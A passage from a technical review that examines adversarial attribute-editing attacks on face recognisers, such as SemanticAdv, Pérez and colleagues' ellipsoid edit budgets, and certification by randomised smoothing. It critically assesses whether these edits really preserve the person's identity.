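Suwała and colleagues conclude that age edits disturb identity strongly and gender edits only moderately, whereas Shen and colleagues found that gender edits disturbed it most. The two rankings are hard to compare because they come from different recognition models and different edit strengths. The size of edit needed to change a label also differs between attributes. A classifier may label a face as male after a slight change but label it as old only after a large one.

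The penalty helped a lot with smiles but little with making people older, probably because of the video frames in the training data. Interviews show how a face changes when someone smiles or turns their head, but not how it will look in thirty years, so the data contained little evidence about which parts of ageing preserve identity.

Glasses also remained a problem. Suwała and colleagues ranked the faces by how strongly a classifier detected glasses, edited their age, ranked them again and computed the correlation between the two rankings. On a scale where 100 means an identical order, the correlation was 39 for PluGeN4Faces, 38 for PluGeN and 34 for StyleFlow. After a gender edit it was 80 or higher for all three. They suggest that the training data contained no young people with glasses, which would prevent the methods from learning to separate glasses from age.

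### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some diffusion-based editors copy the approach developed for GANs and move a latent code along a direction for each attribute. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) reports that the directions for different attributes are also coupled in these editors, which makes it hard to preserve the details that an edit should leave alone. Its own method uses a GAN to edit image features, then uses the edited features to guide a diffusion model that generates the image.

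*All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) separates attributes with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal values so that only a few of the new values are active at a time. Each edit then changes only a few of these values. In the example pictures, the method made a person look older and added Christmas decorations at the same time while keeping the person's glasses, and it kept more of the person's features than a competing method did.

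*Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) similarly limits how many parts of the latent code an edit may change. It improves on PPE, an older text-guided editor that added make-up to a man's face and altered his identity when told only to add a fringe. Fringes and make-up probably occur together in the training photographs, mostly on women. In the example shown, the restricted version added the fringe and kept the face recognisable.

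Projection is still in use. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) edits individual facial muscle movements, such as raising the inner part of the eyebrows, and found that some edits made glasses appear. Projecting the edit direction against a glasses direction, as InterFaceGAN does, suppressed the glasses. The paper also compares projection with a gentler correction, which estimates each direction while accounting for movements that tend to occur together. Projection removed more of the overlap between movements, while the gentler correction could leave a small, physically plausible overlap, as when raised cheeks accompany a smile. Removing every correlation can therefore make an edit less natural.

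## SemanticAdv and its seventeen attributes assumed to keep identity

Researchers who attack face recognisers with attribute edits have mostly dealt with identity drift by choosing attributes that sound unlikely to change identity. In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) carried out impersonation attacks with 17 attributes that they call "identity-preserving". They published the work at a computer vision conference in 2020, and later researchers have used it as a baseline.

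SemanticAdv drew 1,280 people at random from the CelebA celebrity photographs and paired each with a different person, the target. It attacked each source photograph 17 times, once per attribute. The generator StarGAN added the attribute if the face lacked it or removed it if the face had it, and a search then altered the result until the recogniser matched it with the target.

The four attacked models had 50 or 101 layers and used either a softmax classification objective or a cosine objective related to ArcFace's. They output "match" when the distance between two embeddings is below a threshold. Qiu and colleagues set thresholds for false match rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. For the 101-layer softmax model, the loosest threshold is 1.244 and the 1-in-10,000 threshold is 0.597.

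### Which attributes they chose

Qiu and colleagues name all 17 attributes beside their example pictures. The grouping here is only for convenience.

| Kind | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Expression | smiling, mouth slightly open |
| Hair | blonde hair, wavy hair, bangs (a fringe), receding hairline |
| Eyebrows | bushy eyebrows, arched eyebrows |
| Skin and face shape | pale skin, bags under the eyes, chubby |
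| Make-up and accessories | heavy make-up, lipstick, rosy cheeks, earrings, eyeglasses |
| Age | young |

Qiu and colleagues justify the choice by saying these attributes mainly reflect facial expression and hair colour, but only three of the seventeen do: smiling, an open mouth and blonde hair.

"Young" is the most doubtful choice. CelebA labels most of the example faces as young, so for them the edit makes the person older. In the GANalyzer experiments, more than a third of the faces aged by about 12 years no longer matched their originals. A receding hairline and bags under the eyes are also signs of age, and "chubby" changes the outline of the face.

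People easily recognise a friend who has put on glasses, so glasses alone do not change the true label. But the generator also has to redraw the eyes behind the lenses, and in InterFaceGAN's measurements adding glasses moved a face's embedding at least as far as ageing did. The generator may also change age or gender along with glasses, because these attributes are entangled in its training data. Lipstick and heavy make-up carry a similar risk. If nearly all the wearers in the training photographs are women, adding lipstick to a man may make his whole face more feminine.

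Qiu and colleagues report no test to support their selection of the 17 attributes. They seem to have judged the attributes by what the words mean, but identity drift depends on what the generator changes when it is given each attribute. If age and hair colour are part of identity, as in the survey by Nickabadi and colleagues, at least two of the 17 always change the person's identity.

### Mixing feature maps instead of setting the attribute

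StarGAN's encoder turns a photograph and a list of attribute values into a feature map (a large block of internal numbers), and its decoder turns the feature map into a picture. This gives an attacker two ways to make a partial edit.

The simpler way is to set the attribute to a value between the old and the new one. If c is the original attribute list and c_new the edited one, the generator receives

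c* = αc + (1 − α)c_new

The attacker controls only α, a single number between 0 and 1. For blonde hair, that amounts to choosing how blonde the hair becomes.

SemanticAdv instead runs the encoder on the photograph twice, once with each list, and mixes the two feature maps:

f* = β ⊙ G_enc(x, c) + (1 − β) ⊙ G_enc(x, c_new)

⊙ means element-wise multiplication, and β holds a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every number in the map. The decoder reproduces the original face if all the weights are 1 and produces the plain edit if they are all 0.

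Suppose a feature map had only two numbers, (2, 6) for the original and (4, 10) for the edit. Mixing them with one shared weight gives points on the line between the two, such as (3, 8). Separate weights can also give (2, 10) or (4, 6). The layer that Qiu and colleagues used has 512 × 28 × 28 numbers, so the attacker controls about 401,000 weights, while the finished picture has only about 38,000 colour values.

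The search adjusts β to minimise

max{κ, d(x*, x_tgt)} + λ·L_smooth(β)

where d is the recogniser's distance between the altered face x* and the target's photograph, κ is the match threshold, and L_smooth penalises neighbouring weights that differ. Once the distance falls to κ, the first term stops changing, so the search has no reason to bring the face any closer to the target.

### What the attribute edit contributes

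The table shows the share of the 1,280 source faces that each recogniser matched with the target, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. A face counts as matched if at least one of its 17 edits succeeded.

| Attacked model | Plain edit, no search | Search over the attribute value | Search over the feature-map weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, softmax | 0.16% | 0.16% | 100% |
| 101 layers, softmax | 0.08% | 0.08% | 100% |
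| 50 layers, cosine | 0.16% | 0.16% | 100% |
| 101 layers, cosine | 0.31% | 0.31% | 100% |

The first column is the control, in which StarGAN makes the edit without any search for a match. The highest figure, 0.31%, is 4 faces out of 1,280, and 0.08% is a single face. At this threshold, about one in 1,000 pairs of strangers matches, so a handful of matches is roughly what chance would produce. At the stricter thresholds, the plain edits never matched the target. Searching for the best attribute value gave exactly the same rates as no search.

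The error therefore comes from the pattern of weights that the search finds between the original face and the edited one, not from the attribute the edit is named after. When SemanticAdv adds blonde hair and the recogniser matches the face with a stranger, the blonde hair is not the cause, so the experiment does not show that recognisers confuse people who dye their hair.

At the 1-in-10,000 threshold, edits to the mouth or eyebrows succeeded less than half the time, while pale skin and glasses worked better. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the recognisers are more robust to changes in local shape than to changes in colour. Another explanation is that paler skin changes the feature map across the entire face, while an open mouth changes only a small part. The weights have no effect where the original and edited maps agree, so the search can change less of the map with a mouth edit.

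The control is also limited because it compares the plain edits only with the target, and so does not test whether they kept the source's identity. If StarGAN had turned a source face into a stranger's, the result would still have failed to match the target, and the control would have given the same near-zero rate. Qiu and colleagues do not report how often a plain edit still matched its own source.

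In an impersonation attack, the match is correct if the edited face now looks like the target. If it looks like a third person, the match is an error, but the true label has also changed, as it did when the chair became a stool and the classifier called it a table.

Two smaller experiments do depend on whether the edited face still shows the same person. In one, Qiu and colleagues trained a classifier to name ten celebrities and hardened it against small pixel changes. It was right on 86.7% of unedited photographs, 46.7% of pictures with adversarial noise and 10% of SemanticAdv pictures. Any edit that changed the person's identity would count as a classifier error, and they give no accuracy for non-adversarial edits. The percentages would also fit a test set of only 30 pictures. In the other, they tested a detector on pictures that another recogniser, VGG-Face, no longer matched with the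 originals. They treated all of these as adversarial, although the selection would also include pictures in which the generator had drawn somebody else.

### A user study of how the faces looked

Qiu and colleagues ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk in which 77 people gave 2,620 answers. In each trial, participants saw an original photograph beside an adversarial version for two seconds, then chose the more "reasonably-looking" image. Five people judged each adversarial image, and nobody did more than 50 trials.

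Participants chose SemanticAdv's adversarial image over the original in 39.1% of trials, compared with 30.3% for a standard attack that adds pixel noise. Both sets of images came from the strictest setting, a false match rate below 1 in 10,000. In a second run at 1 in 1,000, SemanticAdv's share rose to 45.4%. Qiu and colleagues describe 39.1% as close to random guessing, but people who could not tell the images apart would choose the adversarial one half the time, and these participants preferred the original about three times in five. The paper gives the same margin of error, ±1.96 points, for all three figures, which is probably a mistake because 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. Even a margin of 3 points would leave 39.1% well short of 50%.

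The study's participants were not asked whether the two pictures showed the same person. If the generator had replaced a woman with a different, equally lifelike woman, participants would have had no reason to prefer either picture, and the result would still have been the ideal 50%. They saw both faces together, so a question about identity would have needed no new images.

It is also unclear whether the study included the riskier attributes. Its 15 published example faces have only rosy cheeks, a smile or pale skin added. They are probably a sample, because 2,620 answers at five per image come to 524 images. But Qiu and colleagues give no breakdown by attribute, so we can't tell how people judged aged or chubby faces, or whether they saw any. The study therefore supports a claim about realism for some edits, but it didn't test whether any of the 17 preserve identity.

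### How far the pictures fooled other recognisers

A picture transfers if it also fools a recogniser that was not used in the search. The table covers the pictures that Qiu and colleagues made against the 101-layer softmax model, all of which fooled it. Each column pairs the false match rate used in the search with the one used in the test.

| Tested on | Made at 1 in 1,000, tested at 1 in 1,000 | Made at 1 in 10,000, tested at 1 in 1,000 | Made at 1 in 10,000, tested at 1 in 10,000 |
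|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, softmax | 10.8% | 86.2% | 0.5% |
| 50 layers, cosine | 20.2% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 101 layers, cosine | 23.6% | 88.8% | 0.0% |

When both models used the same loose threshold, pictures made against the other models transferred less well, in some cases at rates below 2%. When both used the strict threshold, the transfer rate was zero for eleven of the twelve pairs of models, and the remaining pair had the 0.5% rate shown in the table.

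The rates in the middle column are high because of the gap between the two thresholds. A search aimed at a distance of 0.597 produces a picture well inside the looser limit of 1.244, and part of that margin remains on a different recogniser. A search aimed at 1.244 stops just inside that limit, so a small difference between models is enough to lose the match.

The last column is indirect evidence that the recogniser was wrong. If the edits had turned the source faces into good likenesses of the targets, at least some of the other recognisers should also have matched them at the strict threshold, and almost none did. The 84% to 89% in the middle column could reflect a weakness that the recognisers share, or a slight but real shift in the pictures towards the target's appearance. An attack that transfers this well also weakens any identity check that relies on a second recogniser.

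Qiu and colleagues compared their method with a two-step attack that makes a plain edit with StarGAN and then adds pixel noise with a standard method. At the middle column's settings, the two-step attack transferred in 57% to 70% of cases. Mixing feature maps therefore does more than add noise to an edited face.

### Adding a car to a street

Qiu and colleagues also attacked a model that labels every pixel of a street photograph as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They inserted a car near a pedestrian in a scene's label map, had a generator draw the new scene, and mixed the feature maps of the scenes with and without the car. In their first example, the model stopped labelling the pedestrian, who is still visible. In the second, it labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian.

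Here the edit is supposed to change the correct label for part of the image. Where the new car covers road, a model that changes its output from "road" to "car" is right. If the car hides the pedestrian's legs, "car" is also right there. The error can appear only in pixels that still show the pedestrian, so the evaluator needs a new correct label map for the edited scene.

Qiu and colleagues report a success rate of 83.8%, but this does not separate these cases because it is the share of pixels whose label matches the attacker's target map. That map is wrong only around the pedestrian and correct for most of the rest. If a pedestrian covers 2,000 of the picture's 65,536 pixels and the score covers the whole picture, a model that made no mistakes would match the attacker's map on about 97% of pixels. The success rate therefore can't be used to tell how often a pedestrian disappeared.

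The same issue arises in a milder form in SemanticAdv's attack on a model that marks 68 points on a face. Adding a smile moves the corners of the mouth, so some of the correct points move with it. The attack's goal was to rotate the eye points by 90 degrees or push all the points out of a box, and both errors are much larger than a smile could explain.

### How later attacks supported the same claim

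Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adv-Attribute*, edited faces with StyleGAN, using InterFaceGAN's latent directions for smiling, eyeglasses, moustache, blurriness and pale skin. For each attribute, a small network adds noise to the direction to bring the face closer to the target, while a penalty keeps the noisy direction near the original. They state that editing attributes with the original StyleGAN does not change identity. InterFaceGAN's tests do not support this for glasses, which moved StyleGAN embeddings further than most other edits. The statement also concerns the clean directions, while the attack uses noisy ones. Jia and colleagues concede that nothing strictly guarantees that the change stays within the attribute.

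Jia and colleagues rely on two image measures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of images, and mean squared error compares pixels. On a set of high-quality faces, FID was 74.9 for their method and 138.2 for SemanticAdv, where lower is better. A set of faces can score well on FID by resembling a set of real photographs, even if each face now belongs to a different person. Jia and colleagues also warn that SemanticAdv tends to produce faces that differ significantly from the source's identity when it uses several attributes together, but they do not measure this drift.

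*Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (Yasmeen M., 2023) uses a face verification model trained to predict attributes to select the ones that matter most for each face, then edits them. The paper claims that the edits do not affect how people perceive the face. This claim needs careful checking, because the attributes that matter most to a recogniser may also be the ones by which people recognise the person.

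*Adv-Diffusion* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tries to protect identity through the design of the attack. A face-parsing model separates "identity-sensitive" regions such as the eyes, nose and mouth from the hair, accessories and background. A diffusion model then redraws the picture, guided by the sensitive regions, while the attack pushes it towards the target. This is similar to how ImageNet-E protected its animals, but weaker, because ImageNet-E put the animal's original pixels back at every step, while Liu and colleagues only assume that the diffusion model will tend to keep the guided regions. They attribute the division of the face to cognitive psychology without citing a study. Many people would also notice if a friend's hair changed completely.

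SemanticAdv evaluates its results with FID and two measures of closeness to the original picture, PSNR and SSIM. These scores come from a setting that alters the picture little (parameter T = 50), but the example faces compared with other methods come from T = 1000, where hair, ears and hats change much more. The discussion of image quality also mentions user studies, with results in a supplement. The main text does not report asking people about identity.

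As a baseline for the attack, Liu and colleagues report that between 0.8% and 14.8% of the unedited pairs already matched, depending on the recogniser, at a threshold meant to allow 1 false match in 100. A reported success rate can therefore include pairs that needed no attack. When Jia and colleagues reran SemanticAdv at the same nominal false-match rate, against recognisers not used in the search, it succeeded in 5.8% to 19.4% of cases.

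*Transferable Adversarial Face Attack with Text Controlled Attribute* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed list of attributes with written prompts, such as "A female face with open mouth". StyleGAN2 generates the face, and CLIP scores how well it fits the prompt. To preserve everything else, the training penalises LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look. LPIPS covers the whole image, including hair, clothes and lighting, so it could well rate two sisters photographed in the same chair as more alike than two photographs of one of them taken years apart.

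Li and colleagues also tested faces passed through GAN inversion without any attack, but measured only how often these matched the target. The rates were close to those for the original photographs, between 0.7% and 13.6%. A match rate with the source would have shown whether inversion alone had changed the person's identity. This is possible, since inversion made faces look younger in the ageing study by Luevano and colleagues.

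| Attack | What people judged | What the recognisers compared | Image measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Which image looks more reasonable | Edited face with target; with source only to select pictures for a detector test | None for identity |
| Jia and colleagues | Nothing reported | Edited face with target | FID, mean squared error |
| Liu and colleagues | User studies, mentioned under image quality | Edited face with target | FID, PSNR, SSIM |
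| Li and colleagues | Nothing reported | Edited face with target | LPIPS in training; FID, PSNR, SSIM |

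## Setting limits within which an edited face stays the same person

Qiu and colleagues chose attributes that sounded safe, but did not ask how large an edit could be before the face became someone else's. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues started with that question in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2023). They defined a region of edits around each face that, they argued, would not change the person's identity, and then searched that region for faces that a recogniser gets wrong. If they drew the region correctly, every failure inside it is the recogniser's error.

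### Five directions and an ellipsoid

The method edits faces in StyleGAN's latent space W, along InterFaceGAN's directions for pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses, which remain somewhat entangled. An edit is a list of five numbers δ, one step for each direction v:

w* = w + δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + … + δ₅v₅

Each direction has a budget ε, the longest step that should leave the person's identity intact if nothing else changes. The budgets are 0.5 for pose, 0.5 for age, 0.2 for gender, 0.8 for smile and 0.5 for eyeglasses.

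Checking each budget separately would allow an edit to use all five in full, and the result might well be a different person. Pérez and colleagues therefore limit the combination:

‖δ‖ = √( (δ₁/ε₁)² + (δ₂/ε₂)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² ) ≤ 1

The edits that satisfy this condition form an ellipsoid in five dimensions. An edit can use the full budget along one direction only if its steps along the other four are zero. The ellipsoid is the smallest by volume that contains all of these end points, and it fills about a sixth of the box that separate budgets would allow.

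Suppose an edit uses half of every budget: 0.25 for pose, 0.25 for age, 0.1 for gender, 0.4 for smile and 0.25 for eyeglasses. Each ratio δ/ε is 0.5, so the norm is √(5 × 0.5²) = √1.25, or about 1.12. The edit lies outside the region even though it stays within each individual budget.

When the search reaches a point outside the ellipsoid, it moves to the nearest point on it. This shrinks the five steps by different amounts. In this example, smile keeps 49% of its budget; pose, age and eyeglasses each keep 46%; and gender keeps only 34%, because the ellipsoid is thinnest in the gender direction.

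The formula also ignores the signs of the steps, so an edit that ages a face and adds glasses gets the same size as one that ages it and removes glasses. The two edits probably change the face by different amounts, because an age edit in W already tends to add glasses.

### Budgets set by eye

Pérez and colleagues set the budgets by looking at many generated faces and choosing values at which the result "arguably" still belonged to the original person. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022), reports no test with independent observers, even in its long appendix. The people who judged the faces therefore already knew that each edited face came from the original it was compared with.

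Outside observers don't always agree that an edited face is still the same person. *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023) describes a system trained to preserve identity while making small edits to how attractive, dominant or trustworthy a face looks. Participants agreed that identity was preserved in 73%, 60% and 86% of pairs, respectively. Those edits differ from the five here, so the percentages don't apply to them.

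An edit budget that is too large allows faces of other people, so the evaluation counts a recogniser's correct rejections as failures. If the budget is too small, it excludes valid edits, and the evaluation misses the recogniser's real errors on them.

A single set of budgets for every face is probably too loose for some faces and too tight for others. The preprint notes that a step along the age direction changes many attributes of a child's face but few of an adult's. It also acknowledges that some of its randomly chosen adversarial faces from inside the region did not keep the person's identity. Many of these involved children, or originals that already contained visible generator mistakes. The preprint doesn't report how many faces lost their identity, so we can't subtract them from the results.

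### Accuracy inside the region

Pérez and colleagues used 100,000 faces generated by StyleGAN, treating each as a separate person with one picture, and attacked 5,000 of them. The recognisers were ArcFace and two FaceNet models, one trained on the CASIA-WebFace dataset and the other on VGGFace2.

The recogniser compares the edited face with all 100,000 originals and picks the closest, with no match threshold. An attack succeeds if the closest original belongs to someone else. The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that increases the recogniser's error and returns to the ellipsoid whenever a step leaves it. It ran for 10 steps from each of 10 random starting points.

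The table gives the share of attacked faces that each recogniser still identified correctly when the search could use all five attributes and when it could use only one.

| Recogniser | All five | Pose only | Age only | Gender only | Smile only | Eyeglasses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 84.9% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 95.6% |
| FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | 76.9% | 99.1% | 95.9% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 88.7% |
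| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 71.0% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 86.2% |

Searching all five attributes together found 753 failures for ArcFace, 1,154 for the first FaceNet and 1,449 for the second. ArcFace's single-attribute losses add up to only 6.2 points out of 15.1, so more than half of its failures needed a combination of attributes. For these faces, the claim that identity survived depends on the ellipsoid formula as well as the five budgets.

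A longer search would not have changed the results much. In a separate run with 20 steps and 20 starting points, ArcFace's accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.5% at the usual settings.

The number of people in the dataset mattered more. Pérez and colleagues report that accuracy fell from around 85% with 5,000 faces to around 70% with a million, as expected when each edited face has more neighbours it could be confused with.

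The 100,000 generated faces also probably show fewer than 100,000 different people. *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models* (2023) uses ArcFace to estimate how many identities a generator can produce. For StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator, the upper bound is 1.43 million at a false match rate of 0.1% but only about 18,000 at 1%. If Pérez and colleagues' generator is similar, their dataset contains many pairs of faces that ArcFace would match at the 1% rate. Some of the attack's "wrong" matches may be with faces that people would also take for the original person.

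### Why eyeglasses come first and gender last

To find out which attributes the recognisers were most sensitive to, Pérez and colleagues ranked them by (δ/ε)², the square of the share of its budget that each attribute used in successful edits. Eyeglasses came first for all three recognisers. The order after that was pose, age, smile and gender for ArcFace, and age, pose, gender and smile for both FaceNet models, although the differences among the last three were not statistically significant for FaceNet.

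Pérez and colleagues welcome the low positions of smile and gender in the ranking, since they see no evidence that limited changes in either can fool a recogniser. Gender's small budget could be enough to explain its low position. Suppose a step of one unit along direction i increases the recogniser's error by gᵢ. In the most damaging edit inside the ellipsoid, δᵢ/εᵢ is proportional to gᵢεᵢ, so an attribute's score in the ranking grows with the square of its budget. If a recogniser were equally sensitive to all five directions, smile would account for 45% of the total, pose, age and eyeglasses for 17% each, and gender for 3%.

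Gender's budget would therefore put it last even if the recogniser had no special tolerance of gender changes. But smile had the largest budget and still came fourth or fifth, which is good evidence that smiling matters little. The higher rank of eyeglasses over pose and age is also informative, because all three had a budget of 0.5.

Another experiment in the preprint helps separate the two explanations for gender. It measured the smallest change in a single attribute that fooled each recogniser. This change is given as a multiple of the budget, so multiplying it by the budget gives a distance in the latent space.

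| Attribute | Budget | ArcFace, multiple of budget | ArcFace, distance | FaceNet (VGGFace2), multiple of budget | FaceNet (VGGFace2), distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Age | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Gender | 0.2 | 28.9 | 5.8 | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| Smile | 0.8 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.5 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Gender looks by far the hardest attribute to exploit when edits are measured as multiples of the budget. When they are measured as distance, gender is no harder than age or smile for either FaceNet model, though it is harder than pose and slightly harder than eyeglasses. ArcFace, however, seems less sensitive to gender than to the other attributes. These numbers are rough, because all the edits lie well outside the region and the preprint calls this method unreliable. At about 28 times the budget, the gender-edited faces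 looked remarkably different from the originals.

The small gender budget may still be correct. If a short step along the gender direction makes a face look like another person, a larger budget would have added false failures. But in that case the experiment provides little evidence about gender.

Failures involving eyeglasses are easier to accept as errors, because the region is large enough for glasses to appear or disappear, and putting on glasses doesn't make somebody a new person. Pérez and colleagues note that people also find it harder to recognise someone whose glasses have come or gone. The preprint suggests storing pictures of each person with and without glasses, or asking everyone to take them off.

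### How the score depends on the size of the region

Pérez and colleagues also repeated the PGD attack with all five budgets multiplied by the same number, from a quarter to eight.

| Recogniser | Quarter size | Original size | Eight times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 98.3% | 84.9% | 4.1% |
| FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | 95.4% | 76.9% | 12.6% |
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 93.3% | 71.0% | 7.3% |

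ArcFace is either nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on where the limit is set. Pérez and colleagues warn that edits beyond size 1 could change the person's identity, so the right-hand column can't be treated as a measure of error.

ArcFace also goes from the highest accuracy at the two smaller sizes to the lowest at the largest. If most of the faces at eight times the size show other people, a recogniser that still matches them with the originals is making false matches, and ArcFace's 4.1% could be the best result in the column. Measuring the share of observers who still see the same person at each size would show whether most of those faces do show other people.

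The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) has no fixed limit and looks for the smallest edit that fools the recogniser. It succeeded on all 5,000 faces for each of the three recognisers, but only 3 of the successful edits for ArcFace lay inside the region, along with 10 and 13 for the two FaceNet models. Reporting only the 100% success rate would hide the fact that at most 0.26% of faces had a successful edit inside the region. Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that people may no longer see the original person in the edits outside the region.

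The figure of 3 greatly understates the number of failures in the region, since PGD found 753 there for the same recogniser. FAB tried to match each face with only 10 other people out of 100,000, because trying them all would have taken too long. Its successful edits against ArcFace had an average size of 3.17. The average depends heavily on how many targets and starting points the search uses. In the preprint's tests, it fell from 22.1 with one of each to 2.6 with 20 of each.

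FAB's pictures also cast doubt on the distance as a measure of identity change. The preprint reports that some faces with large edits still shared many features with the original, while some with small edits shared few. If so, no single multiple of the budgets separates the edits that keep identity from those that change it.

### Limits on edits to real photographs

Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, moved this approach from generated faces to photographs. Their attack, BoundStyle, inverts a photograph into StyleGAN3's latent space and searches for a change to the resulting latent code that stops the recogniser from matching the face to another photograph of the same person. The change can go in any direction and is limited only by its length, β. They set each match threshold to allow 1% false matches on unedited faces and tested seven recognisers on 216 pairs from Labeled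 Faces in the Wild (LFW) and 156 from VGG-Face.

| Recogniser and photographs | Unedited | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, LFW | 99.5% | 94.4% | 85.2% | 74.1% | 45.0% |
| ResNet, LFW | 99.1% | 93.5% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 39.5% |
| SwinT, LFW | 99.1% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 78.7% | 52.6% |
| ArcFace, VGG-Face | 98.7% | 80.8% | 71.8% | 52.6% | 34.4% |

Unlike Pérez and colleagues, they tested people on the edited faces. They report that human verification accuracy drops substantially at β = 3, which they describe as a stress test. Part of the fall between β = 2 and β = 3 may therefore be due to faces that no longer look like the same person.

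The defence StyleAT retrains a recogniser on faces edited at β = 3 under their original names. It raised ResNet's accuracy on LFW from 70.8% to 84.3% at β = 2 and from 39.5% to 50.7% at β = 3. The gain at β = 2 is more convincing, since some of the gain at β = 3 could come from the recogniser learning to match faces that really do look like different people. The tests can't rule this out, because they apply the attack only to pairs showing the same person and measure false matches on unedited photographs.

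### Proving that the answer stays the same

An attack that finds nothing doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. Pérez and colleagues therefore also tried to certify the recognisers, as others had certified digit classifiers. They used randomised smoothing, which replaces the recogniser with an average of its answers over many random edits:

1. Add random noise to the five attribute steps, drawn from a normal distribution with covariance Σ.
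2. Generate the face for each noisy code and run the recogniser on it.
3. Take the person whom the recogniser names most often as the smoothed answer. Let p_A be that person's share of the answers and p_B the share of the runner-up.

The smoothed answer then stays the same for every edit δ that satisfies

√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) ≤ ½ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The guarantee covers this averaged version of the recogniser, not the original. Pérez and colleagues used 10,000 noisy faces to estimate p_A for each of 500 people, with a 0.1% chance of error in each estimate.

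If the noise has the same spread σ in all five directions, the guaranteed region is a ball. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, its radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. That is more than the budgets for pose, age and eyeglasses, 3.2 times the budget for gender, and less than the budget for smile. Pérez and colleagues report average radii of 0.67 for ArcFace and 0.58 and 0.53 for the two FaceNet models.

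For a face with ArcFace's average certified radius, the smoothed recogniser provably gives the same name after a gender step more than three times as long as the budget. If the budget is right, the guarantee covers faces of other people, so the recogniser will give two people the same name. The certified digit classifier was excessively invariant in the same way, keeping its answer after people had started to read a different digit. If the faces covered by the guarantee still show the same person, the gender budget is far too strict. The proof doesn't establish which is true, because it concerns only the recogniser's output.

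Pérez and colleagues also fitted the noise to the ellipsoid, making its spread in each direction proportional to that attribute's budget. This gives the guaranteed region the right shape, but if the spread equals the budget, about 96% of the noisy codes still lie outside the region, because moderate changes in five attributes usually give a norm above 1. To certify the whole region, the recogniser would have to name the original person on at least 84% of the noisy faces, assuming that all other answers went to one alternative. If identity does change outside the region, a recogniser that correctly rejects those faces can't be certified over the whole region.

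The paper reports remarkably low certified accuracy inside the region and concludes that stronger attacks could fool these models. Low certified accuracy doesn't show this, because a missing certificate means only that the method could not prove the answer constant. Some of the answers that lowered p_A may also have been correct rejections of a changed face.

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) certified attribute edits before this study. It took the latent direction that adds a moustache to a face and calculated a probability between 0.83522 and 0.83528 that an attribute detector would keep its answers about the other attributes. These bounds are extremely tight, but we can't tell from them whether the remaining 16.5% arises because the generator changed other parts of the face or because the detector made mistakes.

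*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also requires a generator in which each kind of change follows a single latent direction and the picture changes continuously along it. The image generator BigGAN does not meet these requirements without further constraints, because two neighbouring latent codes can produce pictures with sharply different content. A region of latent codes can preserve identity only if the generator changes faces smoothly throughout it, but even a smooth change can end in a different person.

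## Asking people whether two edited faces are the same person

Pérez and colleagues judged by eye how far they could edit a face before it became someone else's. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, left that judgement to outside observers. They generated 10,200 faces, asked the observers whether the faces in 48,000 pairs belonged to the same person, and used the answers as the correct labels for testing three face recognisers.

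The usual practice is to assume that every picture generated from one starting face shows the same person. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (Wu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticises methods that produce synthetic training data for recognisers because they vary the pictures of one invented person without making sure that the identity stays consistent.

### The earlier study of single faces

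Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether recognisers make more errors for some demographic groups than for others. This is hard to measure with ordinary photographs because attributes are correlated in them. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a set of politicians' portraits from Scandinavia and Africa, in which almost no light-skinned women have short hair. If a gender classifier has trouble with short-haired women, its errors in that set will be mostly on dark-skinned women, and skin colour will seem to be the cause.

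They therefore generated faces with StyleGAN2, changed chosen attributes in steps, and had people rate the results. The ratings served as the correct answers and also showed which other attributes the generator had changed by accident. On photographs, the gender classifiers seemed biased by gender and skin colour, but on the generated faces their biases were by gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

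People can rate the gender or age of one face, but judging identity requires comparing two. Liang and colleagues' main contribution was to add that comparison. They were less strict than the 2020 study about how they found latent directions. That study had avoided using a classifier because its biases would affect the directions. Liang and colleagues used a public classifier to label 100,000 generated faces by race and gender, then fitted their directions to those labels.

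### Building the pairs

They used EG3D, a GAN that takes the camera's viewpoint as a separate input, and proceeded in these steps:

1. **Seeds.** They drew 1,000 random faces. One annotator kept 300 that looked realistic and could be turned into the intended races and genders. An algorithm then chose 100 with face shapes as different from one another as possible.
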